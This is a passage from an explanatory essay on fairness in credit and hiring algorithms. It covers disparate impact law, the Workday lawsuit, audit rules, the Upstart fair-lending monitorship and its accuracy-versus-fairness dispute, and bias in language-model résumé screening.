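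Courts do not have to accept the rule's interpretation of the Act. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, they must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A refused applicant can therefore still ask a court to accept a disparate impact claim under the Act. But the Act also protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so applicants refused while the litigation continues may have no remedy whichever side wins.

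Home loans are different because the Fair Housing Act covers them and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still stands. Under that decision, a statistical disparity is not enough unless the complainant can point to a policy that caused it. A federal agency can stop bringing disparate impact cases, but it cannot overrule the Court. A bank can therefore face a disparate impact claim over its mortgages while the Bureau tells it that no such claim exists for its credit cards.

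States also have their own laws. In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its underwriting harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. One disputed input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which meant applicants were judged partly by whether former students had repaid their loans. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers both jobs and home loans.

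The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That argument would be right if lenders could comply only by giving each group its own cutoff, but it is much weaker where a lender can comply by using better data or a different neutral model.

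### Who answers for a score

The best-known American case in hiring is against Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage job applications but does not itself employ the people the software assesses. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

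Employment law mainly regulates employers, so Workday argued that the law did not apply to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable for how it did that job. The judge was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

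In May 2025 the judge in the case provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed as well. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to the state because Workday designs and operates its screening tools there. If that reasoning holds, a state where many software companies are based could influence hiring far beyond its borders.

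Workday responded with two filings on 10 November 2026. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that the three disputed features came from two developers, who trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age collective, and it wants the court to split the collective into individual suits. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

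These arguments work better as objections to a group lawsuit than as a denial of responsibility. If one employer rejects everyone below a certain score and another ignores the scores, their applicants have not been treated the same way, and a single trial might be unfair to both sides. But the vendor can still help decide who is rejected. Suppose a recruiter receives 1,000 applications, sorted by how well each matches the job, and reads only the first 50. No one reads the application in 800th place, because the recruiter chose to stop at 50 and the vendor chose what counts as a match.

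Vendors and employers could each be responsible for the choices they make. The vendor selects the target, the training data and the inputs, so it should be responsible for a score that underrates a group without good reason. The employer writes the job requirements, turns the feature on and decides how far down the list to read, so it should be responsible for using a score where it does not fit the job. When neither choice would have caused the harm alone, both should be responsible. Exempting vendors entirely would leave employers liable for a model they usually cannot inspect, but employers need some liability to have a reason to ask vendors difficult questions. According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

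Applicants also need evidence, and the vendor holds much of it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over data from its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Privilege may encourage companies to test their products candidly, but it makes it harder for applicants to show a disparity or identify a better alternative. California's employment regulations give firms some reason to disclose their tests, because they treat a firm's testing for bias, or its failure to test, as relevant evidence when the firm defends itself.

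The age claims are also weaker because federal age discrimination law frees an employer from liability for a disparate impact if it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court has held that the employer need not show that no better alternative existed, which in effect removes the third step. Some appeals courts have also held that this law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question before trial, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

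### Checking models before anyone complains

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and an applicant rejected automatically may never suspect discrimination. Some governments therefore require firms to examine their models in advance.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law does not set a minimum ratio between groups, so an employer that selects 60% of men and 30% of women can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though the published figure might help someone sue under another law.

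Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but a disclosure rule has little effect unless someone checks compliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

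Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued about its content, so firms relying on descriptions of the original law may have outdated information.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud. It does the same for systems that recruit or select job candidates. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and design for human oversight. A lender or employer that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, and a lender must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act divides duties between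 provider and user in advance, while the American court is still deciding who was responsible.

The original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a firm should check which date applies to it.

Older European discrimination laws apply in any case. They distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. A firm can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. EU law bans discrimination by race and sex in both employment and services such as credit, but by age and religion only in employment. National law can go further, as it did for the Finnish customer whose lender had used age and language.

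### The choices that remain

These laws prohibit some reasons for a decision and some methods of making it, but none requires a lender or employer to satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity or any other fairness metric. Firms can choose among the reasons and methods that remain.

| Decision | Main legal limits | Choices left to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| American credit card or personal loan, under the 2026 federal rule | No use of race or sex; no neutral criterion chosen in order to exclude a protected group | Target, other inputs, cutoff, and whether to look for a less unequal model |
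| American home loan | The same, and no disparity that the lender cannot justify or could avoid with an equally good alternative | Target and cutoff, if the lender can defend them; how much profit to give up for a smaller gap |
| American job | No different cutoffs by race or sex; tests with a disparate impact must relate to the job | What counts as good performance, and which of several valid tests to use |
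| Job in New York City | As for other American jobs, plus a published audit for the tools the law covers | What gap to tolerate, within other laws |
| Loan or job in the EU | No direct discrimination, and no indirect discrimination without proportionate justification; duties for high-risk systems once they apply | Which metric to monitor, and what gap to accept if the firm can justify it |

The invented lender can lawfully keep its cutoff at 80% or lower it to 70%, since either cutoff would apply equally to A and B. If it keeps 80%, the 600 people with a 70% chance of repaying would probably lose a discrimination case in any of these places, provided the lender could prove it refused them only because it expected to lose money.

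## Choosing a model with its trade-offs stated

The invented lender may lawfully keep its cutoff at 80% or lower it to 70%, so someone at the firm has to decide whether to lend to the 600 people with a 70% chance of repaying. In many firms that person is a data scientist. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper by staff of France's financial supervisor, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) object to this because the choice involves strategy and risk as well as statistics. They want the board to set a policy on fairness, just as it sets the firm's appetite for risk, and technical staff to carry it out.

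A lender or employer can make the choice in six steps:

1. Name the good it is distributing and the people the decision affects, including those it is likely to refuse.
2. List the results it will count, then build many candidate models and remove any that would be unlawful.
3. Report what each candidate does to each group.
4. Discard any candidate that another one equals on every count and beats on at least one.
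5. Choose among the rest by a floor, an order of priority or a stated exchange rate.
6. Record the reason, who decided, and what would reopen the choice.

The candidates left after the fourth step form the frontier, the set of available models for which improving any one value means giving up some of another.

### Working through the steps

The good that the invented lender allocates is credit, and the decision affects the 2,000 applicants and the lender's owners. Suppose the lender measures its profit, the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates, and the number of repaid loans and defaults in each group.

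Some candidates are easy to discard. The lottery that gave every applicant a chance proportional to their probability of repaying would lose about 129 units and leave a gap of about 9 points. Making 600 loans in A and 539 in B would earn 330 units and leave a gap of 6 points, with more repaid loans and fewer defaults in both groups than the lottery. The lottery is therefore off the frontier, unless someone values giving every applicant a chance, in which case that chance belongs on the list of counts.

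The measures a lender puts on its list can determine which policies it rules out. The levelling-down policy, with 300 loans in each group, matches the policy with 600 in each on profit and on the gap. It produces fewer repaid loans but also fewer defaults, so it remains an option if the lender counts defaults separately. If the lender instead counts the average benefit to borrowers, using Liu and colleagues' figures for credit scores, the 600-loan policy is better and the levelling-down policy is ruled out. A firm that draws up its list after seeing the results can therefore choose measures that keep almost any candidate.

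The report on each candidate model should include the uncertainty. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender's 30-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way. If the lender compared only 30 young women from each group and found the same gap, the interval would be about 24 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 6 to 54 points. Chhun and colleagues recommend publishing every metric with an interval, the smallest gap the sample could have detected, and how much the result changes when the firm retrains the model. Otherwise a firm might report no disparity when its sample was too small to detect one.

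Along the frontier, raising acceptances in B from 300 to 600, with A unchanged, costs 150 units and adds 210 repaid loans and 90 defaults. That is half a unit per extra loan, about 0.7 units per extra repaid loan, or 5 units for each point by which the gap narrows. Beyond 600, each extra loan costs 2 units, because the next applicants have a 40% chance of repaying.

Setting a *floor* means requiring a minimum for one value and then doing as well as possible on another. If the owners insist on a profit of at least 400 units, the lender can make 100 extra loans in B, which cuts the gap from 30 points to 20.

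An *order of priority* means satisfying one value as fully as possible before considering the next. Putting profit first keeps B at 300 loans even if one more would cost very little, while putting the gap first makes acceptance rates equal regardless of the cost.

An *exchange rate* states how much of one value is worth giving up for another. If a repaid loan is worth r units of profit and a default does d units of harm to the borrower, the 300 extra loans are worth making when

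210r − 90d > 150

If a default does half as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the loans are worth making when r is above about 0.9. Under Liu and colleagues' figures, a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good, so r has to be above 5. The lender can't use the calculation to determine which figure is right, but people who disagree can use it to identify what they disagree about.

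An American lender could not use a separate cutoff for B, but it should still calculate this cost as a benchmark for neutral models. Lowering the cutoff to 70% for everyone adds the same 300 loans in B and another 300 in A, and costs 300 units. A neutral model that approved the 300 people in B for much less would deserve a close look.

The record can be short. The lender's credit committee might write that it kept the 80% cutoff because lowering it to 70% would cost 300 units, that as a result 420 people who would have repaid, 210 of them in B, will not get loans, and that two members disagreed. The committee should also list what would lead it to reconsider, such as a new source of data, a change in the law, or evidence that people scored at 70% now repay more than 80% of the time.

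### When the trade-off is a fault of the model

The invented lender's scores are as good as scores can be, so its trade-off is real. Few lenders are in that position. The cruder lender ignored rent payments and so failed to recognise 100 reliable people in B. Suppose its model grouped them with the 300 people who have a 70% chance of repaying. The model would estimate a 75% chance for all 400, and the lender would expect to lose a quarter of a unit on each. Its staff would report that 100 more loans in B cost 25 units.

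With rent records, the lender could lend to the 100 reliable people at a profit. The apparent trade-off between profit and group B came from missing information. But more data does not always help B. If the new records mostly revealed reliable people in A, profit would rise and the gap would widen.

Chhun and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how common each situation is. Some studies find that accuracy and fairness conflict whenever groups differ in risk, while others attribute the conflict to the choice of variables, poor data or the training method. A firm can't settle the general question, but it can show that it looked for ways to improve both accuracy and fairness before it asked anyone to accept less of either.

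### Equally accurate models that accept different people

A search through many candidate models often finds several that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants can disagree about as many as 20% if they make their mistakes on different people. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for the COMPAS data on reoffending. Switching to another linear model that was roughly as good could have reversed the prediction for 44% of the people in the test data. For decision trees, the figure was 69%.

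Multiplicity is useful to a lender that wants to reduce the gap, because one of the equally accurate models may have a smaller gap. But it also means that an applicant may have been refused only because the lender stopped searching when it did.

Meyer and colleagues asked 358 American adults what should happen in such cases. Each participant read about one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax, or putting employees on probation, and rated the system's fairness. They then learned that a second model performed equally well but gave different results for some people, and rated the system's fairness again. Finally, they chose between pairs of remedies, some of which carried a small extra cost.

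Learning about the second model did not significantly change people's overall ratings, but they had firm views about what to do when the two models disagreed. They chose a human expert's decision in 79.5% of the comparisons that included it, and a random decision in only 27.9% of those that included one. They also disliked simply using the original model, which is what most firms do. More complex models built to resolve the disagreement were fairly popular.

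This is a problem for the philosophers and computer scientists who recommend lotteries. For someone who encounters the system once, an arbitrary model is much like a coin toss, and a human expert may be arbitrary too. Participants may have imagined that they could explain themselves to a person. The study is weak evidence of what refused applicants would want, because it used hypothetical cases, none of them about credit or recruitment, and did not tell participants that the models disagreed about *them*.

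If two models agree about 1,900 applicants and disagree about 100, a loan officer can review the 100 at little expense. If they disagree about half the applicants, reviewing that many would cost too much, and the lender should ask whether its data can support individual decisions at all.

### What fairness has cost in practice

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. It also measured the ratio between acceptance rates for a marginalised group (defined by ethnicity and social position) and for other applicants.

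| Model | AUC | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model (logistic regression) | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model trained with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a model while a second one checks its results for group differences, and penalises the first when the second detects them. The debiased model was more accurate than the simple one and had a smaller disparity, so a lender still using the simple model could have improved on both. Choosing between the debiased model and the neural network did involve a trade-off between accuracy and disparity. Another method, which gives some past applicants more weight in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points (0.011 on the scale in the table).

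Alcarva concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume. That was true for this lender, but the result does not show the cost in money. AUC averages performance over all possible cutoffs, while a lender uses one, so a small overall loss could hide a larger one near the lender's cutoff. The ratio also does not measure whether the newly accepted people repaid. In the mortgage study that Buijsman discussed, closing most of the gap multiplied the measured false positives more than fourfold, so it is not safe to assume that the trade-off is always small.

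Psychologists have long believed that employers must choose between predicting performance well and hiring a diverse workforce, mainly because tests of general mental ability seemed to predict performance best but showed large score gaps between Black and white candidates. Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, recalculated the trade-off after other research had lowered the estimates of how well those tests predict performance. They found that dropping the tests from a set of selection methods generally had little or no effect on prediction and substantially reduced adverse impact. Reaching a four-fifths ratio still reduced accuracy somewhat, though less than psychologists had thought. Some psychologists dispute the lower estimates, and the calculation covers interviews, questionnaires and tests rather than software that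 ranks résumés.

### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public account of a lender facing this choice concerns Upstart, an American company whose AI model approves and prices personal loans for banks and investors. The model uses education data as well as ordinary credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued in a report that using education data penalised people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, and several senators wrote to the company with concerns.

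In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, working with two firms of technical experts. According to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, Upstart volunteered to pay for the work. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average as other colleges.

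The monitor first looked for close proxies, variables that help a model mainly because they reveal a protected feature. It found no evidence that any single variable worked this way for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not rule out that the model combined variables into a proxy.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four public reports, compared approval rates between groups. It treated a disparity as serious if chance was unlikely to explain it and the group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's, a stricter threshold than four fifths. In the latest data, Black, Hispanic and female applicants all had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only Black applicants fell below the threshold. The public reports do not give the exact ratio for Black applicants because Upstart's commercially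 sensitive figures were removed.

That result led the monitor to search for less discriminatory alternatives by trying many combinations of Upstart's variables and many training settings. It measured accuracy with Upstart's error metric, on which higher scores are worse. The metric covers both default and early repayment, since investors lose expected interest when a borrower pays early. Two of the alternatives stood out.

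| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 90% |
| Loans that applicants accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have gained from either model because it earns a fee on each loan, while its partners would have borne the direct loss. The profit estimates assumed that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, but the monitor knew they were not. It had found signs that all three models predicted too many defaults, so some of the extra loans may have been more profitable than estimated.

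The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which was as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default. Model 4 missed slightly more defaulters but wrongly labelled fewer reliable people as likely to default. But Upstart had updated its model by the time the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future updates instead.

Upstart adopted nearly all of it. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), credits the company with testing for disparities before every update, adopting the 90% line and improving its search for alternatives. But Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative may lose. Upstart proposed a special credit programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, which the monitor and the two advocacy organisations declined to endorse.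 The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the main question, how much accuracy to give up, unresolved.

### The value judgement inside the statistics

Both sides accepted that accuracy measurements are uncertain but disagreed about which uncertainty mattered. An invented example with five batches of past loans shows the difference.

| Batch | Error of existing model | Error of alternative |
|---|---|---|
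| 1 | 80 | 84 |
| 2 | 90 | 94 |
| 3 | 100 | 104 |
| 4 | 110 | 114 |
| 5 | 120 | 124 |

Upstart compared the models batch by batch. The alternative was 4 points worse in every batch, so it is almost certainly less accurate on loans like these.

The monitor asked how much the existing model's average error might vary. Here the average is 100 with a standard error of about 7, so a fresh set of batches would often give an average between 93 and 107, a range that includes the alternative's 104. A firm that was willing to use the existing model, knowing its error might be 107, has little reason to reject the alternative for an error of 104. Upstart's real model had a standard error of 10 points, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 did not.

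The two calculations are correct answers to different questions, but neither establishes how much accuracy is worth giving up so that more Black applicants get loans. Under Upstart's rule, any loss of accuracy that the company can measure reliably, however small, outweighs any improvement in approvals. The monitor's rule allows accuracy to fall to the lower end of its usual range and selects the model with the smallest disparity within that range.

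Upstart had a serious reason to prioritize accuracy. It depends on investors who can put their money elsewhere, and it told the monitor that its business rests on making the most accurate predictions possible. Yet it normally updated its model only if the error fell by at least one point, because smaller gains did not justify the engineers' time. If the company can forgo a small gain in accuracy to save that time, it is fair to ask why it cannot do the same to lend to more Black applicants.

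The monitor also had some evidence that small differences between models shrink in use. It trained an alternative model on older loans. On similar data, the alternative was 8.9 points worse than a comparison model, but on loans from a later period it was only 0.4 points worse. This was one experiment, and some information from the later loans had influenced the alternative's design.

The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because the loss it permits depends on how precise the measurement is. The monitor calculated that using 15 batches instead of five would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5. Model 2 would then barely pass, even though neither the model nor its applicants had changed. With enough data, the range might shrink to almost nothing, making the rule as strict as Upstart's. A limit on lost accuracy should instead be based on a view about what the loss is worth.

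According to the monitor's figures, for each 1% increase in loans, Model 2 would have cost partners about 1% of expected profit, and moving from Model 2 to Model 4 would have cost about 1.3%. Partners, advocates and the company could have debated whether the additional loans justified the lost profit, preferably with figures for Black applicants alone. Instead, the monitor framed its rule as a prediction of what a court would accept under disparate impact law, and conceded that a court might side with Upstart. That framing is less useful now that the federal credit rule has dropped the effects test.

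Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative must equal the existing model exactly, firms will rarely adopt one, and elaborate testing may become "window-dressing". Upstart said its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) quotes a company statement that its measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. Kareem Saleh, whose company tests lending models for fairness, told American Banker that reasonable people could disagree about the question.

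### Ways to make the values explicit

Few firms get as far as disputing standard errors. Fintech lenders often regard a model as fair because it doesn't use applicants' gender, because it reaches people whom banks ignored, or because it predicts accurately for everyone. Some also check that losses are the same proportion of lending in every group. The invented lender's 80% cutoff passes all four tests because it ignores group membership, lends to some people in B, uses accurate scores, and has a 10% default rate in both groups. None of the tests would show that the lender refused 370 people in B who would have repaid.

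Companies can also choose a flattering comparison. Upstart told American Banker that it approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional model would. That could be true even if their approval rate were still well below that of white applicants, which is the gap the monitor measured. A credit union using Zest AI's software reported 177% more loans to Black people, but its loans to older people, women and Hispanic people rose by similar or larger percentages. Without the figure for white applicants, readers cannot tell whether the gap narrowed.

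Singapore's financial regulator has tried to make such choices visible. It worked with the industry to develop Veritas, a method and free software for applying the regulator's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. As Chhun and colleagues describe it, a firm identifies sensitive variables, measures disparities, uses decision trees to help select a metric, and documents its trade-offs, with more scrutiny for systems that can do more harm. The principles are not binding. The method is good at getting a firm to work through the questions in order and record its answers, but a firm that has chosen a metric must still decide how much profit to give up for it.

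*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) starts from the consequences of decisions. Its main example is a programme that pays for people's transport to court. Spending the money where it prevents the most missed hearings may leave one group with less than its share. The paper proposes asking people how they would balance attendance against equal spending, then finding the policy that best fits their answers. In credit, the question would be how many units of a lender's profit people would give up for 210 repaid loans and 90 defaults in B.

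The answers would supply the exchange rate that Veritas leaves out, without asking people to pick a metric they may misunderstand. But an average can hide sharp disagreement, and respondents who neither own the bank nor need a loan may be more willing to give up money because it isn't theirs. A lender could use such a survey to find the range of exchange rates people consider reasonable, then let whoever is accountable for the decision choose within that range.

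### When the screener is a language model

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model to read résumés and pick candidates may never specify what outcome the model should predict, as it would if it built its own. The developer has already chosen the training data and trained the model to give answers that people preferred, and the employer adds a few paragraphs of instructions. The developer's choices influence which candidates the model rates highly.

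Chhun and colleagues point out that ordinary fairness tests work poorly for these systems because there is no single correct output to compare with the model's answer, and candidates seldom state their group, though the model may infer it from their wording. They add that training a model to avoid biased answers mostly changes what it writes in simple situations, so bias can return in longer or more unusual ones.

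*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that pattern in a hiring experiment. The researchers had language models assess résumés with varying signs of race and gender. Instructing the models not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Where there was a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, so the size and direction of the effect may be different today.

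An employer would not have chosen this bias, could not say how strong it was, and might assume that any bias would run the other way. Even an employer that welcomed it might be liable for disparate treatment in the United States. Karvonen and Marks also reduced the differences to below 2.5% by finding the directions in the models' internal activity that represented race and gender and neutralising them. An employer that rents a model from its developer usually cannot do this.

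The employer can still test the whole process with its real instructions, its real job descriptions and pairs of résumés that differ only in a name or a college. It should repeat the test with different wording and whenever the developer releases a new version, since an update may change who gets an interview even if the employer changes nothing. Matched pairs show whether race or gender affects the model's output, but the employer needs evidence from the job to determine whether the model can identify good workers.

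### Objections to writing it down

Lawyers may advise a firm not to record that it considered and rejected a model with a smaller gap. In a disparate impact case, the complainant could use that record to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. A record that the firm chose a model to help one racial group could support a discrimination claim from people outside that group. These risks explain why firms often test their models under legal privilege.

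A firm that keeps no record also takes a risk, because an applicant can find a disparity without the firm's notes, and the firm will then have to justify its model. A record of what the alternative would have cost may help, since Relman Colfax thought a court might treat the predicted fall in partners' profit as evidence against Models 2 and 4. Regulators could reduce the conflict by giving some protection to firms that test honestly and act on the results. Until they do, many firms will keep their full records private and publish a summary, as Upstart and its monitor did, so that outsiders can check the reasoning but not all the numbers.

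Others worry about false precision. "Five units per point" sounds scientific, but it rests on estimates of repayment, and the value of a point is a matter of judgement. The remedy is to give ranges and check whether the choice changes within them. If the 300 extra loans in B are worth making at every plausible value of r and d, the uncertainty does not affect the choice. If the choice does change, the committee should write that the figures were not enough to decide the question and explain how it was decided. A firm that refuses to name an exchange rate still uses one, because its choice of cutoff implies that 300 more loans in B are not worth 150 units.

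Lenders can also game published targets, and several experts told American Banker that they would if regulators prescribed metrics for fairness and accuracy. A lender judged only on its acceptance ratio could discourage weaker applicants in group B from applying, which would raise the ratio without any extra loans. Reporting the number of applicants, loans and defaults in each group makes this easier to spot.

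The hardest objection is that managers will choose the model they wanted and write the reasons afterwards. A form with a space for "trade-offs considered" will not stop them. It helps to fix the counts and any floor before anyone sees the results, to keep the rejected models on file, and to let someone outside the team rerun the comparison. Relman Colfax asked Upstart for a process that the monitor could repeat and verify. With such a process, an outsider who finds that the committee rejected a model that would have narrowed the gap with smaller trade-offs can ask the committee to reconsider.
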